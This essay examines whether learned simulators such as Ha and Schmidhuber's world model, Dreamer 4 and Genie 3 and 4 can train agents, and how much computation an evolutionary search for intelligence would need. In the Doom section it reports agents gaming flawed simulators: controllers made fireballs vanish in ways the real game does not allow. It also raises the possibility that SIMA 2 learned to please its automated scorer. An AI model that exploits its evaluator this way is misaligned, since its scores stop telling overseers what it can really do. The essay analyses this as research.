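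## Can learned simulators supply increasingly realistic worlds?

POET, PAIRED and ACCEL select from worlds that a program can already generate, so they can't add anything about reality that the program lacks. A learned simulator might add what is missing, because its realism comes from recordings instead of a programmer's description. If this works, designers could make the agents' world more realistic by training the simulator on more recordings.

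### Training a simulator and practising in it

Suppose a company wants a simulated kitchen for a household robot.

1. A robot acts in a real kitchen while a computer records what the camera shows, which action the robot takes, and what the camera shows next.
2. Gradient descent trains a network to predict the next image from the earlier images and the action. The network usually gives probabilities for several outcomes, because a dropped egg may break or roll away.
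3. The network also learns to predict the reward, and whether the attempt is over.
4. For practice, the computer gives the network a starting image. The agent chooses an action, the network generates the next image, the agent responds to that image, and so on. The real kitchen plays no further part.
5. Gradient descent or selection changes the agent's policy so that it earns more of the predicted reward.

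An agent can practice in such a simulator without breaking real plates, and it can return to the same moment as often as needed. But the network always made predictions from real images during its training, whereas during the agent's practice it makes them from its own output. If it draws a cup slightly wrong in one frame, the mistake affects the next frame too. The agent also tries actions that nobody took in the recordings, so the network has to predict their results without recorded examples.

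### Ha and Schmidhuber's dream

In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built agents from three parts. The vision part compresses each image into a short list of numbers. The memory part, a recurrent network, predicts the next list from the current list, the action and what came before. The controller computes each action from weighted sums of the current list and the memory part's internal activity.

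Gradient descent trained the first two parts on recordings of random play. The controller was small enough (867 parameters in the first experiment) for an evolutionary method to find good parameter values. This setup is close to the proposal, except that selection acts only on the controller, which makes the decisions.

In the first experiment, the controller trained in a real racing game and used the memory part only as an extra source of information. Without the memory part, the car wobbled through sharp corners and scored 632 on average. Adding it raised the average to 906, just above the 900 needed to solve the game. The memory part had been trained only to predict images, without information about rewards, so it had learned something useful for driving from prediction alone.

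The second experiment used a version of the shooter Doom in which monsters throw fireballs from across a room. The agent gets a point for every time step it survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as success. The memory part learned to predict what the agent would see in the next step and whether it would die. It then replaced the game, and the controller evolved entirely inside this "dream" version.

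Some early controllers learned to move in ways that kept the dream monsters from firing, or made a fireball disappear as it began to form. No movement has these effects in the real game. The controller could find such tricks efficiently because it had access to the memory part's internal activity, as if a player could read a game engine's memory.

Ha and Schmidhuber reduced the cheating by making the dream more random. A setting called the temperature controls how often the simulator generates unlikely outcomes. Suppose the memory part gives a new fireball a probability of 20%. At a temperature of 1, fireballs appear 20% of the time. At 0.1, the simulator favours the likelier outcome so strongly that a fireball appears about once in a million steps. At 1.3, the chance rises to about 26%. Controllers that evolved at different temperatures had these average scores:

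| Temperature | Score in the dream | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Two of the five controllers had nearly perfect dream scores, the highest of the group. In the real game, both did worse than an agent that moved at random, which scored 210.

At a temperature of 1.15, the simulated game was harder than the real one. Tricks that relied on a particular flaw in the simulator no longer worked reliably, so the controller had to learn to dodge. Higher temperatures added more randomness and made the simulated game too hard to learn much from, although the controller that evolved at 1.30 played more cautiously and scored more consistently. Only tests in the real game showed which temperature was best, so the simulator could not completely replace the game.

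The recordings of random play were good enough because the games were simple. In a harder game, a random player would never reach most of the world, so Ha and Schmidhuber expected agents would have to keep exploring and collecting new recordings for the simulator. Their vision part reproduced the brick pattern on Doom's walls in detail but missed road tiles that mattered in the racing game. The factory robot's small model had the same problem when it predicted the indicator lights instead of the damaged parts.

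### How much a small error can cost

A standard bound shows why a nearly correct simulator may not be good enough. Let ε be the L1 distance between the true and simulated probabilities of the next state, which is the sum of the absolute differences over all possible next states. For example, if a cup falls over 1% of the time and otherwise stays upright, but the simulator makes it fall 0.5% of the time, the two differences are 0.005 each and ε is 0.01.

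Suppose ε is never larger than this for any state or action, all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the simulator gets the rewards right. If γ is the discount factor, then for any policy, the total reward in the simulator differs from the total in reality by at most

γε / (2(1 − γ)²).

With γ = 0.99, a policy can receive a total reward of at most 1/(1 − γ) = 100. With ε = 0.01, the formula gives 49.5. An error of half a percentage point in each prediction could therefore make the simulator's estimate of a policy's total reward wrong by almost half the maximum.

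The figure of 49.5 is the sum of the errors that each step can add. An ε of 0.01 means the simulator moves 0.5% of the probability from the right outcomes to the wrong ones. At worst, a wrong outcome changes the value of everything that follows by 100 points, so a single step adds 0.5 to the error, or 0.495 after discounting. Later steps can add the same error, and with this discount factor the steps together count as 100, which gives 49.5.

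Looking less far ahead greatly reduces the possible error. With γ = 0.9, the same ε allows an error of at most 0.45 out of a maximum of 10.

The bound assumes the worst case at every step, and most errors do far less harm. If a simulator puts a cup in slightly the wrong place, the error rarely has much effect on what happens later. But a rare mistake about something fatal can come fairly close to the bound. For example, suppose a robot on a high walkway earns one point per step. In the simulator it never slips, so its value is 100. In reality, it has a 0.5% chance of falling at each step and earns nothing after a fall, so its value is 67.

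Selection makes even harmless-looking simulator errors matter more. Suppose a thousand policies would all score 50 in reality, and the simulator's scores are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of 5. The highest simulated score would be about 66, purely by luck. With ten policies it would be only about 58, so a larger population makes the top score more misleading.

Selection can still work if the policies' true scores differ. If those scores also have a standard deviation of 5, the winner among a thousand policies will appear to score about 73 but actually score about 61, which is still much better than average. Systematic flaws are more dangerous than random errors. A trick that makes fireballs disappear works in every round, and the offspring of the agent that found it can inherit and improve it.

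### Dreamer 4

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) applies this approach with a much larger system in Minecraft, a game in which players explore a world made of blocks, gather materials and make tools from them. Finding a diamond takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, because each tool is needed to get the materials for the next. The paper's agents, called Dreamer, learned to find diamonds without recordings of human play, but they needed up to 100 million steps in the game. A physical robot could hardly practise that much without damaging itself or its surroundings.

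Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned without playing the real game at all. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, gave it 2,541 hours of recorded human play, including the players' actions and events such as obtaining an item. Training had three phases:

1. A network with two billion parameters learned to compress the video and to predict each frame from the earlier frames and actions.
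2. It learned to imitate the players on 20 tasks, and to predict the reward for completing each one.
3. The agent practised inside the simulator, starting from moments in the recordings. Only its policy and its estimate of future reward changed, while the rest of the network stayed fixed. A penalty kept the policy close to the human play it had learned to imitate.

Two design details keep the simulated world from being too easy. In the second phase, half of the training clips showed players completing a task. The network learned how to act from these clips, but it learned how the game works only from an ordinary selection of clips, because it would otherwise have predicted success too often. The part that generates the world also has no information about the agent's task, so the agent can affect events only through its actions.

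The researchers then tested the agent in 1,000 hour-long games in new worlds. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them and an iron one in 29%, and it found a diamond in 0.7%, or about seven games. An agent based on Gemma 3, a Google model already trained on a huge amount of text and images, made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Practice in the simulator helped most with the hardest items. Even before this practice, an agent built on the video-predicting network imitated the players better than one built on Gemma 3, which supports the idea that a network learns things useful for action by learning to predict.

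Dreamer 4 was the first agent to find diamonds from recordings alone, but it is still far less reliable than an experienced player. It also followed a fixed list of instructions from one task to the next, so it did not have to work out the sequence of tasks itself.

People tested Dreamer 4's simulator by playing inside it. They completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall and riding a boat, compared with five in the best earlier simulator, a large version of a system called Oasis. After a player had placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to add large structures that the player had not built. Dreamer 4's simulator can use only the last 9.6 seconds of play, so someone who buries a chest and returns a minute later may not find it there. Items in the player's inventory also sometimes change for no reason.

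The agent can learn a 20-minute job in this simulator without imagining the whole job at once, because it practices in short sessions and learns to estimate how much reward will follow each one. With its discount factor of 0.997 and 20 actions a second, a reward 50 seconds away counts for about 5% of its full value. Under the assumptions of the value-error bound, an ε of 0.01 would allow an error of up to 554. The maximum possible error is 333, so the bound guarantees nothing. Dreamer 4 made progress anyway, so the errors of a good simulator can be much less harmful than the worst case.

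### Worlds from a text prompt

Dreamer 4's simulator covers one game, while Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates many worlds, such as a narrow canyon in Iceland with a river at the bottom, from text descriptions. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, report that users can move through these worlds in real time at 24 frames per second. A world stays largely consistent for several minutes, and the simulator can use what it generated as long as a minute earlier. Users can also type in events, such as a change in the weather. Designers could use these events to prepare agents for surprises.

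However, agents can't do much in Genie 3's worlds. Parker-Holder and Fruchter say that the range of direct actions is limited, and Hafner and colleagues note that Genie 3 accepts only camera movements and a single general "interact" button. Parker-Holder and Fruchter also say that interactions between several independent agents are still hard to simulate and that Genie 3 cannot reproduce real places accurately.

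*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) tested whether practice in some of these worlds helps in others. The agent, SIMA 2, is a version of Google's language model Gemini trained to play video games with a keyboard and mouse. The researchers let it practise in Genie 3's urban scenes and tested it in natural ones. Most of the tasks were to find something, such as a lollipop in a sweet shop or a red mushroom. A separate Gemini model scored a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, and SIMA 2 trained on the scored attempts.

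Scores rose on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most of the natural tasks, where the agent had not practised. This is encouraging for the proposal, because what the agent learned in one kind of world helped it in another.

This experiment is only a first step, though. Genie 3 generated both kinds of scene, so any errors common to all its worlds would have affected both. Both also used the same kind of automatic scoring, so SIMA 2 may have improved partly by learning what the scoring model rates highly. The researchers had adjusted the scoring instructions to agree with human preferences on a small set of videos, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out. SIMA 2 also began as a capable language model, so the experiment shows little about what a population of simple agents could learn in such worlds.

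Google DeepMind announced Genie 3's successor, Genie 4, on 27 October 2026. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* calls it the company's most realistic and interactive world model so far and says that Gemini models help keep its scenes coherent. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model* reports that it simulates collisions, air flow and human movement better than Genie 3, and that its scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as before. That comparison is probably with Genie 3's one-minute memory, since the company had already claimed several minutes of general consistency for Genie 3.

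Two minutes is a tenth of the time an experienced player needs to find a diamond. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* reports that details can drift in longer simulations and that only trusted testers had access at first. Most of the claims about Genie 4 therefore come from its maker. More convincing pictures are also weak evidence of better physics, because earlier models produced videos that looked good but broke simple laws of motion.

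### From the simulator to the real world

One way to prepare agents for reality is domain randomisation, which means training them in many versions of a simulator that differ at random. In a simulated kitchen, designers might vary the friction of the floor, the weight of the cups, the lighting and the delay before the robot's arm responds. The agent then looks for the policy π that maximises

E over m [ V(π, m) ],

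where m is one version of the simulator and V(π, m) is the reward that the policy earns in it. If the designers think the floor's friction is about 0.5 but aren't sure, they can train the agent on values from 0.3 to 0.9. A policy that works across this range should also work if the true value is 0.6. OpenAI used this approach to train a robot hand called Dactyl, which could manipulate a Rubik's cube although its policy had learned only in simulation.

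Raising the temperature in the Doom experiment had a similar purpose, but it made individual events more random. Domain randomisation usually changes the rules once, at the start of an attempt, then keeps them fixed, so an agent with a memory can work out which version it is in. A robot that feels its foot slide on the first step can walk more carefully for the rest of the attempt. This creates the same pressure towards fast learning as the toy pipeline, where every trial takes place in a new box.

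Randomisation covers only the differences the designers thought of. If no simulated kitchen contains spilled oil, varying the friction from one kitchen to another does not prepare a robot for a slippery patch on an otherwise normal floor. A robot trained on a very wide range of friction may also walk slowly on every floor, because it must be ready for any of them.

Designers can also correct the simulator with real data. They test the agent in reality, record what happens, train the simulator on the recordings, and let the agent practise again. This is especially useful against cheating, because agents exploit the simulator in situations that the original recordings did not cover. If a controller relied on fireballs disappearing in the simulator, real tests would soon produce recordings of fireballs that did not disappear. The agent may then find another flaw, so the designers have to repeat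 the process.

Real tests are too slow to be the only way of selecting agents. Giving each of a thousand agents 100 two-minute attempts would keep one robot busy for 139 days, and the results would still be too imprecise to separate agents of similar ability. An agent that succeeds in 50 of 100 attempts could easily have a true success rate anywhere from 40% to 60%. It is more practical to eliminate most candidates in the simulator and test only the best few in reality. This works only if the simulator's ranking is roughly right, and the Doom scores show that designers cannot assume it is.

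Companies are beginning to use learned simulators for physical machines. Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4's simulator on recordings of a robot, and people could then steer the simulated robot to pick up objects, turn over a bowl and move a towel. The Free Press Journal describes an experiment in which the model Gemini 4 Argon broke robot tasks into steps and Genie 4 simulated them, so that researchers could rehearse a task before a robot attempted it. The same article, citing Wikipedia, says that the self-driving-car company Waymo adopted Genie 3 in February 2026 to build a driving simulator. These uses show that learned simulators can represent real objects and roads well enough to interest engineers, but they don't measure how much a machine improves after practising in one.

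### Facts that no recording contains

Even a perfect training method can't put facts into a simulator that its data and its designers lack. Let W be an unknown fact about the world, D everything that goes into the simulator, and A an agent that learns only inside it. A basic theorem of information theory says that

I(W; A) ≤ I(W; D),

where I measures, in bits, how much one thing reveals about another. However long the agent practises, it cannot know more about W than D reveals.

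For example, suppose a café has always charged between £2 and £4 for a coffee. A simulator trained on its sales will also generate customers at £8, because it produces an output for any price. But unless we can infer from sales at lower prices how many people would pay £8, the simulated customers' behaviour is a guess, and an agent trained in the simulator will learn from it as if it were accurate.

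Dreamer 4 gives a small example of this limit. Minecraft's main world, the Overworld, has forests and oceans, while a separate region, the Nether, has lava and red blocks. A simulator trained only on Overworld video generated poor continuations of scenes from the Nether. Adding video from the Nether and another region, without records of the players' actions there, let the simulator predict the results of actions in those regions fairly well, with 76–80% of the improvement that action records from every region would have given. The simulator could apply what it had learned about actions in one region to another, but only after training on video from both.

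Reed (2026) takes this objection much further in *The Goodhart Singularity*, arguing against the idea that AI systems could become superintelligent inside a data centre by automating AI research. He starts from the premise that AI systems become good at what they can practise. For most kinds of work, there is plenty of writing about the job but no record of the steps involved in doing it. He compares learning from such writing to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. More efficient learning can't solve this, because it still needs some relevant data.

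The SIMA 2 results support his distinction between describing a task and doing it. The SIMA Team found that two ordinary Gemini models, already trained on a great deal of text about games, completed only 3.2% and 7.0% of the tasks in SIMA 2's training games. They needed training on actual play to become competent.

Reed gives two reasons why simulated practice can't fill the gap. One is that a system without access to the real task can't tell whether it is improving. He points out that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming test. The title of his essay refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Selection makes its score a target in every round, so the law applies directly to the proposal. The automatic scores in the Genie 3 experiment carry the same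 risk.

His other reason, which he calls more speculative, comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Some facts do not exist until people act. Nobody can look up the demand for a new kind of product, because buyers form their preferences when they meet it and see what others do. A simulator cannot learn this demand from recordings, since there is nothing to record until someone offers the product. Reed concludes that AI systems will have to acquire most skills through slow and expensive use in the real economy.

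### What simulation can add

The theorem limits what an agent can know, but practice can still make that knowledge far more useful. The rules of chess determine which moves are best, but nobody can find those moves just by reading the rules. DeepMind's AlphaZero became stronger than any human player by playing against itself, without studying human games, so its skill was not limited to what people had already tried. Its simulator followed the exact rules of chess and therefore had no errors for AlphaZero to exploit. Mathematical proofs are similar, because a program can check every step exactly.

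Reed illustrates his side of the argument with the board game Twilight Imperium. He spends weeks planning a strategy alone, and his plans fail within minutes of the start of a twelve-hour game. But this game also has exact rules, so a program, unlike Reed, could practice by playing it thousands of times against opponents with different styles. That practice wouldn't cover the habits of Reed's friends, but the program would probably still be much better prepared than he is.

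Known physical laws can also let a simulator cover situations missing from its recordings. Astronauts in the Apollo programme practised landing on the Moon before anyone had done it. Engineers could build useful simulators because they knew the Moon's gravity, the mass of the spacecraft and the thrust of its engine. They could not work out from the laws of motion whether the ground would support the spacecraft, so NASA sent unmanned probes to find out.

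Designers could likewise program the laws they trust and train a network on recordings to supply the rest, such as how a towel folds or how pedestrians behave. This is plausible because networks with built-in mechanics have successfully recovered forces from data. Programming the known laws would also leave fewer things for the simulator to get wrong when an agent does something new. The approach works less well for markets, politics and friendships, where nobody knows laws of comparable accuracy.

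For those cases, a simulator might teach agents how to find out what they don't know. In a simulated café whose customers have different tastes and budgets in every trial, an agent could not learn what real customers want, but it could learn to try several prices, watch who comes back, and avoid drawing conclusions from one quiet morning. If those habits let it learn quickly in a real café, it would not need to know the customers in advance.

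Reed anticipates a version of this reply. He doubts that researchers could tell which learning method is best without testing the methods on a varied set of real problems. DeepMind tested AdA's quick adaptation only in the kind of simulated world it had trained in. Whether this kind of ability would carry over to a real café depends on how the simulated customers behave. If they chose at random, the agent would learn that experiments are useless. If they never haggled, complained or told their friends about a better café next door, the agent would be unprepared for customers who do.

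## How much computation would selection need?

Richer simulated worlds take more computation to run, and a population of agents has to live in them for many generations. The proposal therefore depends on having enough computation for the whole search. The usual reason for optimism is that natural selection has already done something similar, turning simple nervous systems into human brains without any foresight.

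Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two versions of this argument. The first is that evolution produced intelligence blindly, which suggests that the problem is not very hard and that clever engineers should be able to solve it by some method. The second is that computers will soon be fast enough to run as much selection as evolution did, and that this will produce similar results. The proposal depends on the second. Both assume that intelligence was not extraordinarily hard to evolve.

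### What one success shows

We cannot tell from human evolution whether intelligence like ours evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because in both cases everyone who wonders about the question lives on a planet where it evolved. Similarly, Ngo could not infer from human evolution that suitable environments are common. The difference affects how much computation selection would need. If evolution succeeds on one planet in a million, a computer would have to repeat the whole process about a million times to expect one success.

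Whether we can escape this objection depends partly on how people should reason from the fact that they exist, which philosophers have not settled. Under the "self-indication assumption", people should favour hypotheses on which more observers like them exist. Someone who started out thinking the two cases equally likely would then consider the first 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the second, which would rescue the argument from evolution. But the assumption would then nearly settle a question about biology without any biological evidence. Under the main alternative, the "self-sampling assumption", people should reason as if they were a random member of the set of observers. Our existence is then no evidence about the difficulty, and we need evidence from facts that the existence of observers does not guarantee.

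Shulman and Bostrom find two kinds of such evidence. The first is that some abilities evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses and crows separately evolved good memories and tool use, so these abilities probably don't require extraordinary luck once a nervous system exists. However, all these animals inherited their neurons from the same ancestor, so evolving neurons could have required such luck. The step from a crow's abilities to a human's could also have required it, since only our lineage took that step.

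The second kind is timing. Call a step "hard" if it would take longer, on average, than the planet stays habitable. If intelligence requires n hard steps in a row, the chance of completing them all by time t is proportional to tⁿ. If n is large, nearly all successful planets finish just before time runs out. Intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear on Earth, which will probably stay habitable for about another billion. With seven hard steps, 21% of successful planets would finish as early as Earth did, but with a hundred, fewer than one in a billion would. Evolution therefore probably did not need a long series of lucky accidents. It may have needed a few, and we can't tell from the timing how unlikely each was.

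This is moderately good news for the pipeline. Its designers start with working networks, so they skip the origin of neurons, and the evidence for a gradual path is best for the period after neurons evolved.

### Cotra's estimate

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the best-known estimate of how much computing evolution did. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, counts it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Her calculation is short:

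1. The first nervous systems appeared around 600 million years ago, which is roughly 10¹⁶ seconds.
2. About 10²¹ animals were alive at any moment. This is a typical estimate for nematodes, a group of tiny worms.
3. The average animal's nervous system performed about 10⁴ FLOP per second, since most animals were about as simple as a nematode.
4. All the nervous systems together therefore performed 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10²⁵ FLOP per second, and 10²⁵ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP in total.

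Including large brains hardly changes the result. If each human brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, all the human brains alive today perform about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second. That is less than the worms perform, and for most of history there were far fewer people.

The largest AI training run with a public estimate is much smaller. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, estimates that xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and still listed it as the largest known run in July 2026. On Cotra's numbers, animal evolution used that much computation every 50 seconds. Newer models may have used more than Grok 4, but outsiders often have to guess. For example, Epoch AI marks its figure of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4 as speculative.

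The gap is a factor of 200 trillion. The compute used in training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate it would close the gap in about 20 years. But much of that growth came from higher spending and electricity use, which can't keep rising so fast for two decades.

A deliberate search would probably need less than 10⁴¹ FLOP, for several reasons. Population sizes in nature, such as the number of worms in the soil, depend on the food supply and not on what would make the search efficient. Luck often decides which animal survives, while a designer can test an ability directly. Much of natural selection also went into traits an engineer does not need, such as resistance to parasites. Shulman and Bostrom say that these savings could amount to 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they know of no good way to narrow this down. Cotra adds that AlphaStar, which plays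 StarCraft at a high level, used about 10²³ FLOP in training. Evolution used that much computation in its first hundredth of a second, when no animal was more intelligent than a jellyfish.

Cotra treats her figure mainly as an upper limit. She put the probability at about 90% that 10⁴¹ FLOP or less would be enough to train, with 2020 methods, an AI that transforms the economy, but at only 10% that the requirement would be close to evolution's. Her lowest yardstick, the computation a human brain does from birth to age 32, is 10²⁴ FLOP. Training Grok 4 took 500 times as much. The gap between the two figures mostly reflects how much a learner inherits and how much it has to learn for itself.

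Ahuja and Schmidt's draft, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, estimates the upper bound differently, starting from all the energy that Earth received from the sun. If every creature had turned that energy into computation as efficiently as a human body or brain does, the total would be 2 × 10⁴⁰ or 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, slightly below Cotra's figure. Most sunlight never reached an animal, so the true total was probably far lower. Shulman and Bostrom's estimate extends much higher because they allow for detailed simulations of every neuron. Their range is 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second for a year, or about 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP in total.

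### The cost of the world

These figures all exclude the computation needed to simulate an environment. Evolution took place in a world that already existed, but a computer has to calculate what each creature sees and what happens when it moves. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, argues that this could raise the total by many orders of magnitude. He estimates that Minecraft needs about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second. He also mentions a weather-forecasting supercomputer that performs 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to simulate just the atmosphere at coarse resolution.

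Cotra expects running an environment to take much less computation than running the agent in it. Whether this is true depends on the size of the agent's brain. If a human-sized brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, giving it a private copy of Minecraft adds 0.05% to the computation. For a worm whose brain performs 10⁴ FLOP per second, the same game takes 50 million times as much computation as the brain. If every worm in Cotra's calculation had its own copy, the total would rise from 10⁴¹ to about 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP. If a million worms shared each copy, and sharing required no extra computation, the game would still take 50 times as much computation as the brains.

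This is a problem for a pipeline that starts with very small networks, because simulating the world takes most of the computation in the early stages unless the world is as simple as a ball in a box. Designers therefore have a computational reason to use graded environments as well as an educational one, since they can save the most demanding worlds for agents whose networks are large enough to use them. Learned simulators don't avoid this problem, because they are large networks themselves. Dreamer 4's has two billion parameters, so running it would take far more computation than running a tiny agent inside it.

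Ahuja and Schmidt tried to estimate how much computation the environment would need, but gave up because they could not make progress. Nobody knows how simple a world can be and still produce general intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that a close copy of nature would be best, because designers could build a world that tests reasoning more directly and leaves out details such as the chemistry of soil. They also consider putting the agents into robots, which would make simulation unnecessary. But robots learn no faster than real time, so repeating the important stages of evolution might take millions of years.

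### Winfield's energy bill

Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory asks what the search would cost in energy. Winfield, in *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, writes the total as

E = g × p × e,

where g is the number of generations, p is the size of the population, and e is the energy needed to simulate and test one creature.

To estimate e, the energy needed for one test, Winfield starts with a simulated robot whose network is about the size of a nematode's, with 302 neurons. Running it takes about 9 joules an hour, roughly 2,000 times as much as a real organism of that size uses. A human brain has so many more neurons and connections that simulating it might take 10¹⁰ to 10¹² times as much energy. Testing a human-like creature also takes much longer, because it needs years to learn. Winfield's rough estimate for one test is 10¹⁷ joules, or 0.1 exajoules.

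He then multiplies by a million to cover the generations, the population, competing species and failed attempts, which gives 100,000 exajoules. People used about 539 exajoules in 2010, so the search would take nearly 200 years of worldwide energy use at that rate.

Winfield calls the factor of a million very optimistic, and I agree, since a single species of a thousand creatures would reach it in a thousand generations, even with no failures. But he also assumes that every creature has a human-sized brain, although most of the population would be much simpler for most of the search, and he bases his per-operation figure on small robots rather than specialised chips.

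A modern AI chip performs around 10¹² FLOP per joule, so the two estimates can be converted to the same units. At that rate, Winfield's 100,000 exajoules would be enough for 10³⁵ FLOP, a millionth of Cotra's figure. Her 10⁴¹ FLOP would take 10²⁹ joules, or about 190 million years of the world's energy use in 2010. The estimates differ mainly because Winfield assumes a short search with creatures that each take a lot of energy to run, while Cotra counts every worm that ever lived. Neither figure is a forecast, but even the lower one is 200 million times the computation used to train Grok 4.

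Winfield also warns that, in his experience of writing robot simulators, each additional 1% of accuracy takes far more than 1% extra computing and programming. If that holds generally, the resources needed to make agents' worlds more realistic will rise steeply just when the agents themselves are also needing more computation.

### What a round of selection can teach

Selection is costly partly because each test yields so little information. In the toy pipeline, designers keep the best 100 of 1,000 networks. A trait that one network in a thousand has can therefore become at most ten times as common in a round. In general, keeping k of N candidates adds at most

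log₂(N/k)

bits of information to the design of each survivor, which is 3.3 bits here. The designers may have measured the networks' forecasts on millions of frames, but all of that shrinks to a single verdict on each network, keep or discard. The human genome holds about 6 billion bits. If selection had to choose each of them, at 3.3 bits a round, it would need nearly two billion rounds.

Mixing the designs of two parents makes better use of this information. A descendant can inherit a good mutation from each parent, whereas without mixing, the networks carrying those mutations compete and one of the mutations is lost. In a simple mathematical model from 2009, the physicist David MacKay found that a population that mixes can gain on the order of √G good genes per generation, where G is the number of genes, while one that doesn't gains about one. Mixing works best when genes contribute separately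 to success, but the weights of a neural network usually depend on each other, so a mixture of two good networks is often a bad one.

Gradient descent gets far more information from each test. For a network with a million weights, it calculates a million numbers, each estimating how the error would change if one weight changed. This takes only about three times as much computation as making the forecast. The numbers are noisy and overlap, so they carry less information than a million independent measurements would, but together they indicate how to adjust the whole network at once.

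Evolution strategies, the method that POET used to train its robots, lie between the two. The program makes N copies of a network, adds a random change εᵢ to the weights of each, and measures each copy's score Fᵢ. It then moves the original weights in the direction

(1/N) × Σ Fᵢ εᵢ,

so changes that led to high scores count for more. With enough copies, this approximates the gradient. With fewer copies than weights, the result points mostly in irrelevant directions, and the share of the step that goes the right way is only about √(N/d), where d is the number of weights. For a thousand copies and a million weights, that is 3%.

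### Where selection still helps

Gradient descent needs a score that changes smoothly as the weights change, but many of the scores that matter for the proposal jump between outcomes. A program either runs or crashes, and an animal in Hahm's world either reproduces or dies. Selection can use such scores because it only requires a way to tell which candidate did better. It can also compare designs that aren't connected by small adjustments, such as two different architectures.

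Selection also suits parallel hardware. Thousands of computers can each test a different candidate and report back a single number, whereas computers that share the work of gradient descent must constantly exchange large amounts of data. Testing candidates in parallel takes less time but does not reduce the total computation.

Evolution strategies work on much larger networks than we would expect from the 3% figure. In 2025, researchers from Cognizant AI Lab and elsewhere used them to fine-tune language models with billions of weights, and needed only 30 altered copies in each round. This probably worked because a trained model already has most of the skills it needs, so many small changes improve it. A network with random weights lacks those skills, so we can infer little from this result about how well selection could train one from scratch.

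Program search shows the same contrast. AutoML-Zero, the Google project from 2020 that inspired Llopart, began with empty programs. It repeatedly copied the better programs, randomly inserted, deleted or altered instructions in the copies, and removed the oldest programs. It eventually reinvented small neural networks trained by gradient descent, a method that usually outperforms selection, and then found refinements such as averaging the weights over time. But these networks were for small image problems, and researchers had already known for years about nearly everything the search found.

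Most random edits to a working program break it. More recent systems use edits suggested by a language model instead. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, used Gemini models to propose changes to programs, tested the results automatically, and kept the best. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best known method had needed 49 since 1969. In the ASI-Evolve experiments of 2026, about 1 in 13 candidate architectures beat the human-designed baseline.

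The limit of log₂(N/k) bits still applies to these systems, but selection has much less to do because the language model, trained by gradient descent on human writing, already supplies sensible candidates. Selection of this kind is a useful last stage, but it needs little computation only because the rest of the computation was done earlier, when the model was trained.

### Is evolution a good analogy?

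Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the search is unnecessary. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he accepts that an outer process might tune some settings of an intelligent system, such as the number of layers. He doubts that programmers will rely mainly on such a process to invent the system's learning algorithm without understanding the result.

Byrnes's main argument is that automated search works best on algorithms that run quickly, so that a computer can test millions of them, and that are too complicated for people to write. A program that recognises trucks in photographs is a good example, because it runs in an instant but has to cover countless shapes and colours. Learning algorithms suit search poorly, because one test can occupy a supercomputer for weeks and the principles behind them are simple enough for people to discover. Byrnes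 therefore compares the human genome to the code that engineers write, and a person's lifetime of learning to the training of a network, so that only the engineers correspond to evolution.

He also notes that the Wright brothers studied birds but did not breed generations of aircraft. Likewise, when he wrote the essay, people had invented every widely used learning algorithm by hand.

AutoML-Zero is a partial counterexample, though Byrnes could reply that it found nothing better than what people already had. A stronger counterexample came in 2025, when Google DeepMind researchers reported in *Nature* that an automated search had found a rule for learning from rewards that beat hand-designed rules on a standard set of Atari games. However, the outer search used gradient descent within a framework that people had designed. The result supports Clune's view that learning algorithms can be learned,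 but it gives little evidence that selection in the narrow sense can find them.

Quintin Pope objects to the analogy because evolution accumulates information so slowly. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he mainly disputes the idea that AI systems will suddenly leap ahead as humans did, but his argument bears directly on how much computation selection would need. An animal learns throughout its life, and nearly all of that learning is lost when it dies. If a human brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Humans advanced quickly once culture let them pass on some of their knowledge. Pope calculates that even if only a ten-thousandth of what they learned survived each generation, culture would still accumulate information about 100,000 times as fast as evolution.

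With a fixed budget, AI developers get the best results by training one large network rather than millions of small ones that they later delete. OpenAI could predict some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth of the computation or less, so it did not need to try out many versions at full size. Pope also cites experiments in which a popular method for teaching networks to learn quickly worked about as well after researchers removed almost all of its inner learning.

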